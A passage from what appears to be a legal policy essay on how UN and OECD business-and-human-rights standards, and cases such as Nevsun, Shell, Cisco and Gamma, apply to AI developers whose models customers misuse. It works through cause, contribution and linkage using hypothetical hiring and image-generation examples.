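Progress on the draft treaty is slow. The session in October 2025 drew 63 states, according to *11th Session of the Open-Ended Intergovernmental Working Group on Transnational Corporations* (2025) by CIDSE, a network of Catholic development organisations. Only 35 attended a consultation in May 2026. Franciscans International's *UN prepares to continue negotiations on new treaty for transnational corporations* reports that delegates there were still divided over the preamble and the definitions. Before the October session, CIDSE (2026) said it thought the draft handled several issues badly, including victims' access to courts and accountability across whole value chains. It wanted negotiators to put substance before speed and regarded the European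 Union's engagement as crucial.

Governments also disagree about which companies the treaty should cover. A footnote to the 2014 resolution excludes local businesses registered under domestic law. When the 2025 session opened, Peggy Hicks of the UN human rights office said the treaty could set clear standards for business and ensure a level playing field, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Day 1* (2025). A treaty that left out local firms would not do that. The gap would matter for AI because a small app maker with customers in one country can do a great deal of damage with a licensed model.

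Even a finished treaty might not settle the dispute between Ruggie and Bilchitz. The drafts since 2018 have mostly placed obligations on states, which would have to regulate companies, require due diligence from them and make them liable for harm. The treaty would then apply to a developer through national law, as the Covenants do now, though that law might be much stricter.

### Nevsun: forced labour at an Eritrean mine

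Victims have meanwhile tried to give human rights standards legal force in national courts. *Nevsun Resources Ltd. v. Araya* (2020) began in British Columbia, where three Eritrean men sued a Canadian mining company that indirectly owned 60% of Eritrea's Bisha mine. The men said that Eritrea's military service programme, which could keep people for years, had forced them to work at the mine for subcontractors tied to the army and the ruling party. They described beatings and a punishment in which guards tied a man's arms behind his back and left him in the sun.

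The men relied partly on customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they believe the law requires them to. Canadian judges treat these rules as part of Canada's common law unless a statute conflicts with them. Nevsun asked the courts to strike out the claims before trial, arguing that customary law does not bind companies. A court may strike out a claim only if it is "plain and obvious" that the claim will fail.

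In Nevsun Resources v. Araya, five of the Supreme Court of Canada's nine judges held that it was not "plain and obvious" that companies enjoy a "blanket exclusion" from direct liability under customary international law. Justice Rosalie Abella wrote for the majority that some international norms reach private parties. Seven judges also rejected Nevsun's argument that Canadian judges could not examine the conduct of a foreign government. Two of the four judges who dissented on customary law argued that an international ban on a practice does not by itself give victims a right to damages.

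The parties settled confidentially later in 2020, so no court decided whether customary law made Nevsun liable. The ruling still helps victims because it lets them argue the point at trial, and a company facing trial has a reason to settle.

*Nevsun* probably applies to few AI cases. The claims concerned slavery, forced labour, cruel treatment and crimes against humanity, which almost every state accepts as prohibited. A Canadian developer might face a similar suit if it supplied a model to manage conscripted workers, or if a foreign government forced people to label its training data. A claim over sexual images made with an ordinary consumer app would be very hard to bring under *Nevsun*.

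### Shell: a duty without a number

Milieudefensie, the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth, took a different route against Shell. Six other organisations and more than 17,000 Dutch citizens joined its case, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands*. They relied on Dutch tort law, which requires everyone to observe an unwritten standard of proper social conduct, so they did not need to show that a treaty bound Shell. Judges decide what that standard demands in each case.

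In May 2021 the District Court of The Hague used human rights to decide what the standard required of Shell. The judges drew on the rights to life and private life in the European Convention, and on the UNGPs. They treated the UNGPs as an authoritative statement of what companies should do, even though Shell had no legal obligation to follow them. They ordered Shell to cut net emissions by 45% by 2030, compared with 2019. The order included the emissions of Shell's suppliers and customers, but for these Shell only had to make its best efforts. Customers account for around 90% of Shell's emissions, according to Insurance Journal's *Shell in Top Dutch Court Fight Over Call to Slash Emissions* (2026).

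The Court of Appeal overturned the order in November 2024 but kept much of the reasoning behind it. It agreed that human rights shape the standard of care and that Shell has a duty to limit its emissions. But it found that Shell was already on course to cut emissions from its own operations by more than the claimants wanted. It could not determine what percentage cut in customers' emissions climate science required of an individual oil company. It also thought an order to cut those emissions might achieve nothing, because Shell could stop reselling other companies' fuel and a competitor would take over the trade.

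Both sides can therefore call the result a success. Shell calls it a complete rejection of the claims, whereas Milieudefensie (2026) emphasises that Shell already has a duty to reduce its emissions. Milieudefensie took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which heard it on 22 May 2026. Clark (2026), in *Dutch Supreme Court to decide Shell’s duty to slash emissions*, noted that it was billed as the first time a country's top court would consider such a duty. The case was still pending in October. According to Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, the judgment is expected in the second or third quarter of 2027, after an advisory opinion from the court's advocate general.

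In April 2026 Milieudefensie filed another suit over Shell's plans to produce more natural gas, NL Times reported in *Netherlands* (2026). According to Sarliève's *Courts Are Doing Their Part on Climate. But Is Anyone Else?* (2026), a Paris court ruled on 25 June 2026 that TotalEnergies must account for the emissions from its customers' use of its oil and gas.

*Shell* matters more for AI than *Nevsun*, because most of the harm from a general-purpose model also occurs when customers use it. If a Dutch court applied the same reasoning to a developer, the UNGPs would help define what a careful developer does, and the duty could extend to what customers do with the model. The developer could also use Shell's defence, arguing that people who want explicit images would switch to another model, particularly one they can download and run themselves.

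That defence seems weaker for a developer. The appeal judges struggled because they had to choose one company's share of a worldwide reduction. A court dealing with sexual images of children would not need to work out a fair share. It could order a developer to add a specific safeguard, which would protect at least the people that developer's customers would otherwise have targeted. But the developer could still dispute how well any filter can work.

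### Cisco: surveillance technology for China

The case against Cisco, the American maker of networking equipment, has the facts closest to those of an AI supplier. Practitioners of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, sued the company in California in 2011. They alleged that it had developed and customised surveillance technology that helped Chinese authorities find and arrest them, and that it knew the authorities would torture the people they caught. Cisco denied wrongdoing. *Supreme Court kills suit claiming Cisco’s technology helped China persecute Falun Gong* (Sherman, 2026) describes a 2008 company presentation that claimed Cisco's products could identify over 90% of Falun Gong material on the web.

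The plaintiffs relied mainly on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in federal court over wrongs that violate international law. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Supreme Court had suggested that judges could allow a small number of modern claims under the statute if the international rule was as clear and widely accepted as the eighteenth-century ban on piracy. The Court later limited such claims further, barring suits against foreign companies in 2018 and holding in 2021 that general corporate decision-making in the United States was not enough to support a suit over abuse abroad. A federal appeals court nevertheless revived much of the Cisco suit in 2023.

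On 23 June 2026 the Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that courts may not create any new type of claim under the Alien Tort Statute of 1789. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that the class of permissible claims left open by *Sosa* "is a null set." The Court also held that the Torture Victim Protection Act, which one plaintiff had used against two Cisco executives, does not cover people who aid and abet torture. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the ruling shut out virtually every future claimant under the 1789 statute.

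The Court decided who may sue in the United States, not whether Cisco had helped China persecute anyone or whether companies have duties under international law. The majority suggested that the political branches or other international actors might provide redress, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court’s Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* treats as speculation.

If an American developer adapted a model to identify members of a religious minority for a foreign police force, the people arrested would now have no claim under either statute, even if they could prove that the developer knew the purpose. They would have to rely on state tort law, which raises difficult questions when applied to events abroad, or on a new act of Congress. Export controls might stop the sale but would not compensate the victims. The Tennessee plaintiffs can use domestic law because their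 injuries happened in the United States.

In Canada, the same people would at least have a legal argument. A developer's location may therefore determine whether it faces a trial over its part in foreign repression, which is a strange way to allocate responsibility for the same act. A treaty could remove the difference, but only if the United States joined it.

### What soft law does in practice

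Lawyers call standards such as the UNGPs *soft law* because nobody can sue to enforce them directly. They still affect companies' legal duties, mostly through other rules.

Human rights law can affect the standard of care, as in *Shell*. A company's own promises can matter too. In *Vedanta v. Lungowe* (2019), the UK Supreme Court allowed Zambian villagers to proceed with a claim against a British parent company over pollution from a copper mine, partly because Vedanta had published material describing its supervision of its subsidiaries. A developer that advertises how closely it monitors its customers may similarly help a victim argue that the developer took on a duty to monitor them. Unfortunately, this gives developers some incentive to promise less.

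Companies can turn the standards into obligations to each other through contracts. A developer can require an app maker to respect human rights, forbid particular uses and cancel the licence after a breach. These terms are legally binding, but usually only the parties can enforce them. The girl in state C could not ordinarily sue the app maker for breaking its promise to the developer, although she might use the contract as evidence that both companies knew of the danger.

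Public buyers can do the same on a larger scale. Norwegian law requires public authorities to have routines for promoting respect for human rights when a purchase carries a risk of violations. A city buying a chatbot for its welfare office could refuse any bid that lacks an impact assessment. A supplier that wanted the contract would then have to carry one out, whatever its government's position on a treaty.

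The European Union's sustainability reporting standards also draw on soft law. They take their account of due diligence from the UNGPs and the OECD Guidelines, so companies that must report have to describe their human rights impacts in those terms. Several countries also require the due diligence itself. Even a voluntary statement can have legal consequences. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the Supreme Court of California allowed a consumer to sue Nike for false advertising over its public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. Nike settled the following year for $1.5 million, paid to a labour monitoring group. A developer that publishes a human rights policy and ignores it could face a similar claim, although the plaintiff would probably be a misled customer, not the person harmed.

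## Causing a harm, contributing to it, and being linked to it

In the Shell case, judges used the UNGPs to work out what a careful company should do. A court that took the same approach to an AI developer would have to establish how the developer was involved in the harm. The developer's involvement also matters to victims, because under the UNGPs they can expect compensation only from companies that caused the harm or contributed to it.

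### The three forms of involvement

The United Nations set out the forms of involvement in Guiding Principle 13 and the response to each in Guiding Principle 19. A company *causes* an adverse impact when its own acts or omissions are enough to bring it about. *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), a UN guide to the principles, gives the examples of a restaurant that routinely discriminates against customers by race and a factory that exposes its workers to hazards without proper safety equipment. The factory may cause harm entirely by omission. A company that causes a harm must stop it and repair it.

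A company's actions can be "enough" to cause a harm even when others had a part in it. In the guide's diagram of causing, a third party may have pressured or helped the company. A factory owner who saves on masks because a customer forced the price down has still caused the workers' injuries.

A company *contributes* when it substantially helps, enables or encourages another to do harm, or does harm together with others. An internet provider contributes if it gives a government user data that officials use to trace and prosecute dissidents. So does a clothing brand that changes an order at the last minute without changing the deadline or price, pushing its supplier to break labour standards. A contributor must stop its own part in the harm, repair its share of the damage, and use its *leverage* (its ability to change another party's harmful conduct) to reduce whatever harm remains.

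A company is *directly linked* to a harm if it neither caused nor contributed to the harm, but a business relationship connects the harm to its products, services or operations. The guide's example is a retailer whose supplier breaks its contract by passing embroidery work to children in their homes. The retailer has to use its leverage to get the supplier to stop. It may choose to compensate the children but does not have to.

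The word "directly" in "directly linked" is a little misleading, because a linked company can be several contracts away from the victim. The link must be between the harm and the company's product. If a developer licenses a model to an app maker and customers use the app to make harmful images, the developer is linked to those images, provided it did not contribute to them. The model does not link the developer to the app maker's underpayment of its office cleaners.

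A company's leverage over its customer does not determine whether it caused a harm, contributed to it, or is linked to it. A company with no leverage may still be linked to harm the customer causes, although it will have fewer ways to respond.

### The 2017 opinion on banks

Companies have a reason to dispute the line between contributing to a harm and being linked to it, because it determines who must repair the harm. In early 2017 the Thun Group, whose members included Barclays, Deutsche Bank and UBS, published a paper arguing that banks would generally cause or contribute to harm only through their own activities, such as how they treat their staff. On that view, a bank that financed a dam would at most be linked to the flooding of nearby villages and would have no duty to repair the harm. AI developers could make much the same argument by describing their own activities as training and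 licensing models and saying that customers are responsible for the rest.

Ruggie (2017), in *Comments on Thun Group of Banks Discussion Paper*, replied that the UNGPs gave no basis for this. He described a continuum between contribution and linkage. A company's place on it depends on how far the company enabled, encouraged or motivated the harm, whether it could or should have known about the harm, and the quality of its steps to reduce it. In his example, a bank makes a general loan to a private prison company accused of severe abuses. If the bank lends without looking closely into the allegations or setting strict conditions, it contributes to the abuses, even if the loan was not for any particular prison. On this reasoning, a developer could not escape responsibility merely because its model is general-purpose.

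In response to a request from the campaign group BankTrack, the UN human rights office (OHCHR) published an answer on 12 June 2017 that BankTrack (2017) called the office's most detailed guidance to banks so far. OHCHR distinguished encouraging harm from enabling it. A bank encourages harm through a specific act, such as advising a client to cut costs on a building project when the cuts make it much more likely that neighbours will lose their livelihoods. Encouraging harm always counts as contributing to it.

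Enabling is harder to judge, because a loan helps a client do whatever it does next. OHCHR described bank lending as an important service to commerce and did not regard it as a contribution to harm in itself. A bank contributes to the harm if it knew or should have known of a risk and did nothing to make the client deal with it. If it knew and took reasonable steps, it is in principle only linked to the harm, even if the harm happened anyway.

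The quality of a bank's due diligence therefore helps decide whether it contributed to a harm or is only linked to it. OHCHR argued that contribution has to depend on what the bank did, not on whether harm followed, because otherwise even the most careful bank would contribute to every harm its clients caused. One awkward result is that two families could lose their homes to identical projects and only one could expect money from the bank involved, because the other family's bank had been careful. OHCHR would answer that the careful bank did nothing wrong and that the client still owes both families a remedy, which is a good answer as long as the client can pay.

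Companies may also collect paperwork to protect themselves. OHCHR partly anticipated this danger and said that policies do not help a bank if its staff ignore them.

BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Risk Mitigation* (2025) applies these ideas to generative AI, using factors from *Taking action to address human rights risks related to end-use* (2020), a paper from OHCHR's B-Tech project on technology companies. A technology company may enable harm by customising a product in a way that makes misuse easier, or by supplying a component that turns out to be critical to the misuse. It may encourage harm through its design or marketing. In BSR's examples, a data supplier contributes to harm when it knowingly sells a developer datasets full of toxic and discriminatory content. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot with "robust safety protections" is linked to harm when bad actors bypass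 those protections to produce disinformation.

The chatbot example depends almost entirely on the word "robust". A developer can take many more precautions than a bank because it decides what its model will refuse to do, whereas a bank's money works the same way for every client. The developer therefore has more to show before it can claim its precautions were reasonable.

### How much help is "substantial"

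The OECD requires a contribution to be substantial. Under the 2011 text of its Guidelines, as reproduced by the civil society network OECD Watch, a company contributes through an activity that "causes, facilitates or incentivises" someone else to cause harm, and "minor or trivial contributions" do not count. The UNGPs contain no such threshold. OHCHR noted the difference but did not think it mattered much in practice, since a company can contribute through a client only if it affects the client enough to cause the abuse or make it more likely.

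"Substantial" is best understood as describing the effect on the other party's conduct, not the size of the deal. One licence may be a tiny part of a software company's sales and still be the reason an employer can identify which workers are organising a union.

The word "substantial" also appears in criminal law. Most international criminal courts have held that a person aids and abets a crime by knowingly giving practical help that has a substantial effect on it. The OECD's standard for companies is easier to breach, because a company can contribute to a harm it did not know about but should have. A supplier of surveillance equipment could therefore fail to meet that standard without committing a crime.

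### The OECD's four scenarios

In its 2026 guidance on AI, the OECD illustrates the forms of involvement with invented companies.

Company V develops and runs a model that produces text, audio and video. It trains the model on public data and on private information that people gave when they subscribed or typed into their prompts. It does not properly tell them this, and the model sometimes reveals their information in its answers. The OECD concludes that V causes the harm to their privacy.

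V built the model, chose the data and ran the service, so no other company had a part in the harm. V needed nobody else to train the model, but a leak happens only when someone types a prompt that brings the information out. The OECD does not treat that person as sharing responsibility with V, which seems right for someone who asked an ordinary question. If a hacker had spent weeks extracting the data, V could argue that it only contributed to the harm, by leaving the data exposed.

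Company X sells a system that monitors workers through cameras, emails, company laptops and internal messages. The system flags signs of fatigue or aggression and frequent negative remarks about the company. Company A, which had reportedly paid fines for unlawful union-busting and for monitoring workers without their informed consent, buys the system for a warehouse. It uses the results in deciding to dismiss employees it believes are organising a union. The OECD says that X contributes to the harm because the system's intended use was likely to cause harm, its design lacked sufficient safeguards, and X sold it to a customer whose record made the harm more likely.

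X also gives the same system to a university for a study of productivity, and the university secretly uses it to monitor its own staff. The OECD says X did not substantially facilitate this harm, because the university's reported use was unlikely to cause harm and there was no reason to consider the university a risky customer. The OECD does not say which category X falls into instead, but X is presumably still directly linked to the harm, since it had a business relationship with the university and its product was used for the monitoring.

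The university case differs from the warehouse case in both the customer's record and its stated purpose, so it is unclear which mattered more. The system has the same weak safeguards in both cases. Suppose X sold it to an employer with a clean record that openly planned to monitor its warehouse. The OECD's reasons about design would still apply, and X would probably still contribute to the harm if the employer then used the system against a union. The employer's clean record would not excuse X much, because the system flags workers who complain. The university's research purpose probably did more than its record to help X's case, although X could have limited the system to volunteers in the study.

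Company Y is developing a system to detect a form of skin cancer. It buys training images from Company B, whose workers label thousands of pictures, many of them graphic. Many of these workers report damage to their mental health. B offers them no support, has no way of hearing their concerns, and operates in a country with little protection for workers. The OECD says Y is directly linked to the harm but does not cause or contribute to it.

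Y could become a contributor by demanding twice as many labels by the original deadline at the original price, which would put it in the position of the clothing brand that squeezes its supplier. The OECD says that even without such a demand, Y's link may turn into a contribution over time if Y keeps buying from B and takes no steps to reduce the risk.

OHCHR reached the same conclusion about banks in 2017. A bank that learns of continuing abuse by a client can raise it with the client's board, persuade other lenders to join in, or make further loans conditional on change. If it goes long enough without doing any of this, it is helping the abuse continue. Neither body specifies how long that is. It would be reasonable to allow less time for worse harms, as the UNGPs do when a company is deciding whether to end a business relationship.

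The OECD is perhaps too generous to Y at the start. If workers had complained publicly before Y signed the contract, Y should have known about the problem from the first day. Under OHCHR's approach, a company that should have known of a risk and did nothing about it has already contributed to the harm, so Y would at first be merely linked to the harm only if it had made some reasonable effort to check.

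### A hiring tool with three companies behind it

The scenarios leave out a common arrangement, in which one company builds a general-purpose model, another turns it into a product and a third uses the product on people. Critics have also complained more broadly about the lack of examples. OECD Watch was disappointed that the OECD had not set out the wide range of harms AI can do. According to Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD criticised the guidance as "risk-agnostic", meaning it made no concrete recommendations about particular risks such as violations of labour rights.

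Suppose a software vendor licenses a general-purpose model and uses it to build a tool that scores CVs. An employer uses the tool to decide whom to interview from 5,000 male and 5,000 female applicants. The tool passes 1,500 of the men (30%) and 900 of the women (18%), so the women's pass rate is 0.6 times the men's. If women had passed at the same rate as men, 600 more of them would have got through.

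In 1978 US federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of discrimination. The tool would have had to pass 1,200 women to reach 0.8. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap, which is about 14 times its standard error.

The gap alone does not prove discrimination, since the men might have been better qualified. Suppose also that the model marks people down for breaks in employment, that more of the women have taken breaks to look after children, and that these breaks do not predict job performance. This is indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral rule puts one group at a disadvantage without a good reason.

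The developer had tested its model for several common biases, but not this one, and published the results. Its licence requires customers to test any hiring tool for discrimination. The vendor checked how often the tool agreed with experienced recruiters but never compared pass rates by sex. The employer bought the tool after a demonstration and interviewed only people who passed.

The employer caused the harm, because it chose how to select people for interview and turned the women away. OHCHR gives discriminatory hiring as an example of how a bank can cause an adverse impact. The employer might object that its own acts were not enough to cause the harm, since it would not have discriminated without the tool. But under the UN guide, a company can cause harm with somebody else's help and without intending any.

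The employer therefore has to stop using the scores and repair the damage. It would need to reassess all 4,100 rejected women, because nobody can tell from the totals which of them would have passed a fair test. It should probably reassess the rejected men too, since some of them will have lost out because of a break in employment.

The vendor contributed to the harm. It built the tool for hiring, and the employer relied on the tool's scores, so the vendor's effect on the outcome was substantial. The vendor also should have known about the risk. The OECD lists CV-sorting software among the uses that other frameworks consider potentially high-risk, and the vendor could have found this problem with a simple count.

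The developer is probably only linked to the harm. Its model is part of the tool, it has a business relationship with the vendor, and it took some care. A critic could fairly object that the preference for unbroken careers came from the model, not from the vendor or the employer, but a developer cannot test every possible criterion in every possible use. The OECD accepts that a company may be linked to impacts caused by hundreds or thousands of business relationships, and expects it to start with the most serious risks. Hiring would rank near the top of those risks, though, so a developer that had run no hiring tests would find it much harder to show that it had taken reasonable care.

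Changing one fact at a time gives the following results. The rows about a filter assume the developer supplied a working one that hid employment dates from the model and removed most of the gap.

| What changes | Developer | Vendor | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Linked | Contributes | Causes |
| The developer finds the problem and clearly warns customers | Linked | Contributes | Causes |
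| The developer finds the problem and keeps quiet | Contributes | Contributes | Causes |
| The vendor removes the filter | Linked | Contributes | Causes |
| The developer removes the filter without telling anyone | Contributes | Linked at first | Causes |
| The employer switches the filter off against the vendor's instructions | Linked | Linked | Causes |
| All three receive an audit showing the gap and ignore it | Contributes over time | Contributes | Causes |

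A warning in the documentation counts in the developer's favor because it is a reasonable step to reduce the risk, but it also proves that the developer knew about it. The warning has to be effective, and a sentence deep in a technical appendix would do little to alert a vendor's engineers. A developer that wrote only that sentence and then watched hundreds of hiring tools launch without testing would be close to contributing to the harm. The warning also removes the vendor's best excuse for missing the problem.

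The vendor's position depends on who removed the filter. If the vendor did, it clearly contributed to the harm. If the developer removed it in an update, the vendor may have sold a tool that was fair when it last checked. That protects the vendor only for a while, because due diligence is continuous and the vendor should test again after a major update. If the employer switched the filter off against clear instructions, the vendor is probably only linked to the harm, unless it made the switch easy to use and promoted it as a way to speed up hiring.

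An ignored audit affects the developer most, turning its link to the harm into a contribution, as happened with Company Y. If the auditor had reported only to the employer, the developer would still only be linked to the harm, unless it should have learned of the problem some other way.

Ignoring an audit is much worse than being fooled by a demonstration, but the employer stays in the same category because the categories describe how a company is involved in a harm, not how badly it behaved. The harm grows after the audit as each new round of hiring adds victims, and the employer can no longer claim that it was unaware of them.

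### Harm spread thinly over many people

Some harms from AI may be too small to count as an adverse impact on any one person. Suppose a chatbot advises women to ask for 1% less pay than it suggests to men with the same job. If ten million women earning $40,000 a year follow the advice and get what they ask for, each loses $400 a year and together they lose $4 billion.

The scheme can handle this case, because the chatbot treats women worse than men and discrimination does not become acceptable when the sums are small. The number of people affected also makes the harm more severe under the UNGPs. A harder case is a chatbot that leaves millions of people slightly worse informed about politics. It would be difficult to show that any one of them had become less able to take part in public life.

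The UN guide's examples of companies accused of contributing to adverse impacts include one that markets high-sugar food and drink to children, with an effect on child obesity. Nobody could trace one child's weight to one advertisement, so the example suggests that a company can contribute to a harm that is visible only in statistics.

That is enough for prevention, since a company can change its marketing or its model without knowing whom it has hurt. It is much less useful for repair, because a company can't compensate people it can't identify. The company could still change its practice and promise not to repeat it, which the UN guide counts as a form of remedy. But governments are better placed to deal with most harm of this kind through ordinary regulation.

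### Many small contributions

The OECD mentions excessive water use by data centres as an example of harm that reaches many people. Suppose twenty data centres, each with a different operator, draw water from the same basin. Each takes an amount that would be harmless on its own, but together they leave local wells dry. No operator caused this harm alone, and each could argue that a twentieth of the water use is not a substantial contribution. The operators do no business with one another, so they are not linked to each other's water use either. If their argument succeeds, no operator is involved in the harm, even though it is serious.

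The philosopher Derek Parfit described a similar problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers each increase the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to feel, and the victims end up in agony. Parfit thought each torturer acts wrongly, since an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

The UNGPs can accommodate Parfit's answer. OHCHR excluded trivial contributions because they do not affect a client's decisions. That reason does not apply to the data centres, which have no client between them and the harm. OHCHR also recognised that a company can contribute directly alongside others, and the OECD's 2026 definition covers activities that cause an impact together with those of others. The sensible question is whether the combined harm was serious and whether each operator knew, or should have known, that the others were drawing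 on the same water.

Dividing responsibility for the repair would still be difficult, as the Dutch appeal judges found when they tried to set a percentage for Shell. OHCHR offers no formula for the shares, leaving them to negotiation or, if the companies cannot agree, to a mediator or a court. It would be better for a water authority to set limits in advance.

The problem is easier in some AI cases because one company has gathered the small contributions. A model may learn insults from a million websites, none of which made a noticeable difference on its own. But the developer chose to collect their text and release the model, so there is no need to divide responsibility among the websites.

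### Anonymous users

A company can be linked to a harm only through a business relationship. In the UNGPs, "business relationship" covers business partners, entities in the value chain and any other "non-State or State entity" directly linked to the company's operations, products or services. That definition does not obviously include a stranger who uses a chatbot under a false name.

The OECD Guidelines, as revised in 2023, count entities that license, buy or use a company's products as business relationships, but generally not individual consumers acting for private purposes (OECD Watch, *Commentary Ch. II Paragraph 17*). According to ECOFACT's *Updated OECD MNE Guidelines redefine business relationships*, the same sentence adds that a company "can contribute to adverse impacts caused by" these consumers.

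If a man makes explicit images of a classmate directly on a developer's own website, then under the OECD's wording the developer either contributed to the harm or has no involvement in it, and cannot be merely linked to it. If he uses another company's app that runs on the same model, the developer may be linked to the harm through the app maker. The rule is odd, since a developer has more control over its own website than over another company's app.

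BSR seems to take a broader view than the OECD, because it says the developer of a chatbot with good safeguards is still linked to what bad actors do with it. The two positions conflict less than they appear to, since many bad actors are not consumers. If a company paid to spread disinformation uses the chatbot, or a government agency uses it for the same purpose, the developer has a business relationship with that customer even under the OECD's wording. But a developer that allows anonymous use often cannot tell such a customer from a private person, and it would be strange for its responsibilities to depend on a fact it chose not to find out.

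In practice the gap is narrower than it looks. A linked company does not have to repair the harm, so the victim does not lose compensation if the user is classed as a consumer. That classification does remove the expectation that the developer will use its leverage over the user, for instance by closing the account. Even this difference may disappear after a complaint. If the classmate reports the images and the developer leaves the account open, the developer then knows about the harm and is making more of it possible, which is enough to make it a contributor whether or not its tie to the user counts as a business relationship.

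## What a developer answers for when others use its model

The UNGPs are easiest to apply to a company that knows who will use its product and for what. The developer of a general-purpose model usually doesn't know either. The same model may draft wills, tutor children, screen CVs and help a man write threats to his former girlfriend.

A product's dangers depend on who uses it, on whom and where, and most of this is not yet settled when a developer trains a model. For this reason, BSR's *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* (2025) concludes that comprehensive risk reduction at the model level may be neither possible nor appropriate. The companies closest to a use may be better able to spot its dangers, but BSR adds that many are small and may lack the money or technical skill to do much about them.

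BSR's example is a chatbot that produces hate speech. Stopping it may take new filters in the app, more training for the underlying model and a cleaner dataset. Different companies may control these, and an app maker cannot clean data it has never seen. If only the party closest to the misuse were responsible for addressing it, some of the most effective measures would therefore be lost.

### The case for holding the developer responsible

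*Foreseeable misuse* is use that a developer did not intend but that a careful company in its position would expect. The main reason to hold developers responsible for it is that their choices affect how often it happens and how many people it hurts, even though they do not know the users. The developer of an image model, for example, decides whether to train it on pornography, whether to teach it to refuse to undress people in photographs, whether to run a second model that checks each picture before the user sees it, and what to require of the app makers who license it.

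The developer also sees more than anyone else in the chain. An app maker with 10,000 customers might notice two who tried to make a fake nude image of a classmate and think little of it. A developer that serves 400 similar apps could see 800 attempts and recognise a pattern. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish reports about accounts they have banned for fraud, hacking or covert propaganda, so they can evidently look for misuse across customers. The drawback is that watching for abuse means reading or scanning what ordinary users type. Some business customers also pay for terms under which the developer keeps no record of their requests. A developer that sells such terms has chosen to know less, and it would be strange if that choice reduced its responsibility.

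OHCHR's B-Tech project reached a similar position from the UNGPs. Its 2020 papers on end use start from the view that a technology company's responsibility extends to what customers do with its products. *B-Tech publishes foundational papers on generative AI* (2023) applies this view to the companies that build the most advanced models, and describes thorough due diligence by these companies as an important basis for managing risk along the whole value chain. On that view, the developer's due diligence supports the app maker's but does not replace it.

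More detailed help has been slow to arrive. B-Tech has a toolkit for building human rights into AI products, which a panel discussed in Geneva on 8 July 2026. According to Research ICT Africa's *Human Rights at the drawing board*, B-Tech was then still working to produce and disseminate its Product-Level Human Rights Due Diligence Guide, the part a product team would need most. At the same event, Pria Chetty, who runs Research ICT Africa, said that a product can comply fully in the country where it was designed and still fail the people who receive it. A fake nude that humiliates a woman in one country may put her life at risk in another, and a developer that consults only people at home may not foresee the second harm.

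### Three objections

Few people would blame Adobe if someone used Photoshop to fake a nude, but there are reasons to hold the developer of an image model responsible. A Photoshop user has to supply the skill and the time, whereas an image model supplies both. A developer that runs the model on its own servers also carries out each edit itself and could decline. Such a developer is more like a photo lab that retouches pictures to order, and few people would excuse a lab that faked a nude of a schoolgirl because a customer asked for it.

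The objection is still right that the user is a wrongdoer. The OECD Guidelines state that expecting a linked company to act does not shift responsibility away from whoever caused the harm. Like OHCHR's careful bank, a developer that took reasonable care is at most linked to the harm.

A more serious objection is that nobody can foresee what millions of people will do with a general-purpose model. Its strength depends on how specific the forecast has to be. The developer of an image editor could not have predicted that a particular man in Tennessee would pick a particular yearbook photograph, but any such developer could have predicted that some users would make fake nude images of girls they knew, since people had been doing this with worse tools for years. In *K.U. v. Finland*, the European Court of Human Rights likewise asked whether the kind of abuse was known.

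But foreseeability alone does not mean a developer contributed to a harm, since somebody will foreseeably use any chatbot to lie. It has to be weighed with how severe the harm is, how much the model adds to what the person could do anyway, and whether the developer had a workable way to reduce the harm. All four factors point to responsibility when a model generates sexual images of real children. The harm from the hiring model that marked down career breaks was much less foreseeable, because its developer would have had to think of that one criterion among thousands. The developer's responsibility grows once customers start reporting the problem.

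The third objection is that safeguards restrict expression, which is also a human right. Suppose an image service receives 100 million requests a day, of which 0.1% are abusive. A filter that catches 95% of abusive requests and wrongly blocks only 1% of the others would stop 95,000 abusive requests and 999,000 legitimate ones, or more than ten legitimate requests for each abusive one. The people wrongly blocked might include an artist, a nurse preparing a lesson on breast examination, and someone mocking a politician.

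Whether that trade-off is justified depends on the harm. In 2018 David Kaye, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, urged companies that moderate content to use the tests that human rights law applies to states, including whether a restriction is necessary and proportionate. A filter that blocks requests to remove clothes from photographs of real people probably passes, because it is narrow and the people it blocks lose little. A filter that blocks discussion of sex, or of a government's record on torture, probably fails. A developer that blocks discussion of torture at a government's request could itself be contributing to a violation. So the objection is a good reason to design safeguards narrowly and measure whom they wrongly block, but it doesn't justify releasing an image editor with weak safeguards.

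### Gamma: spyware for governments

The British National Contact Point has examined a case in which the supplier had far less excuse than a general-purpose developer. In February 2013 Privacy International and four other organisations complained to it about Gamma International UK, part of a corporate group that sold FinFisher. This software, also called FinSpy, infects a person's computer and records conversations, correspondence and address books. The complainants said that Bahrain's authorities had used it on pro-democracy activists, and had then detained and in some cases tortured them.

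The UK National Contact Point (2013) set out Gamma's answers in its initial assessment. Gamma said it sold only to the police and security forces of sovereign states, whose contracts required it to keep their identities secret, so it would neither confirm nor deny that Bahrain was a customer. It said it would not supply the product if it believed the buyer would use it to repress civil rights, but it thought a ban on sales to every country with a criticised record was impractical because the British government worked with such countries on crime and security. It also rejected a remote off switch, saying no customer would buy a system the supplier could shut down.

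The groups had evidence that the malware was Gamma's. Activists had received it in April and May 2012. Its features resembled those Gamma advertised, and analysts had traced links to trade names and sites registered to the company. They also thought the server controlling it was still receiving updates, probably from Gamma. The head of a German company in the Gamma group had told the press that it had not sold the product to Bahrain and that the activists might have received a stolen demonstration copy.

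The British office accepted the complaint and appointed a mediator. According to OECD Watch, Gamma sent an outside lawyer who had no authority to make decisions and did not know the technology, and the parties met only once. In its final statement in December 2014, the office could not verify that Gamma had supplied Bahrain, but it criticised the company for having no due diligence process or binding human rights commitment.

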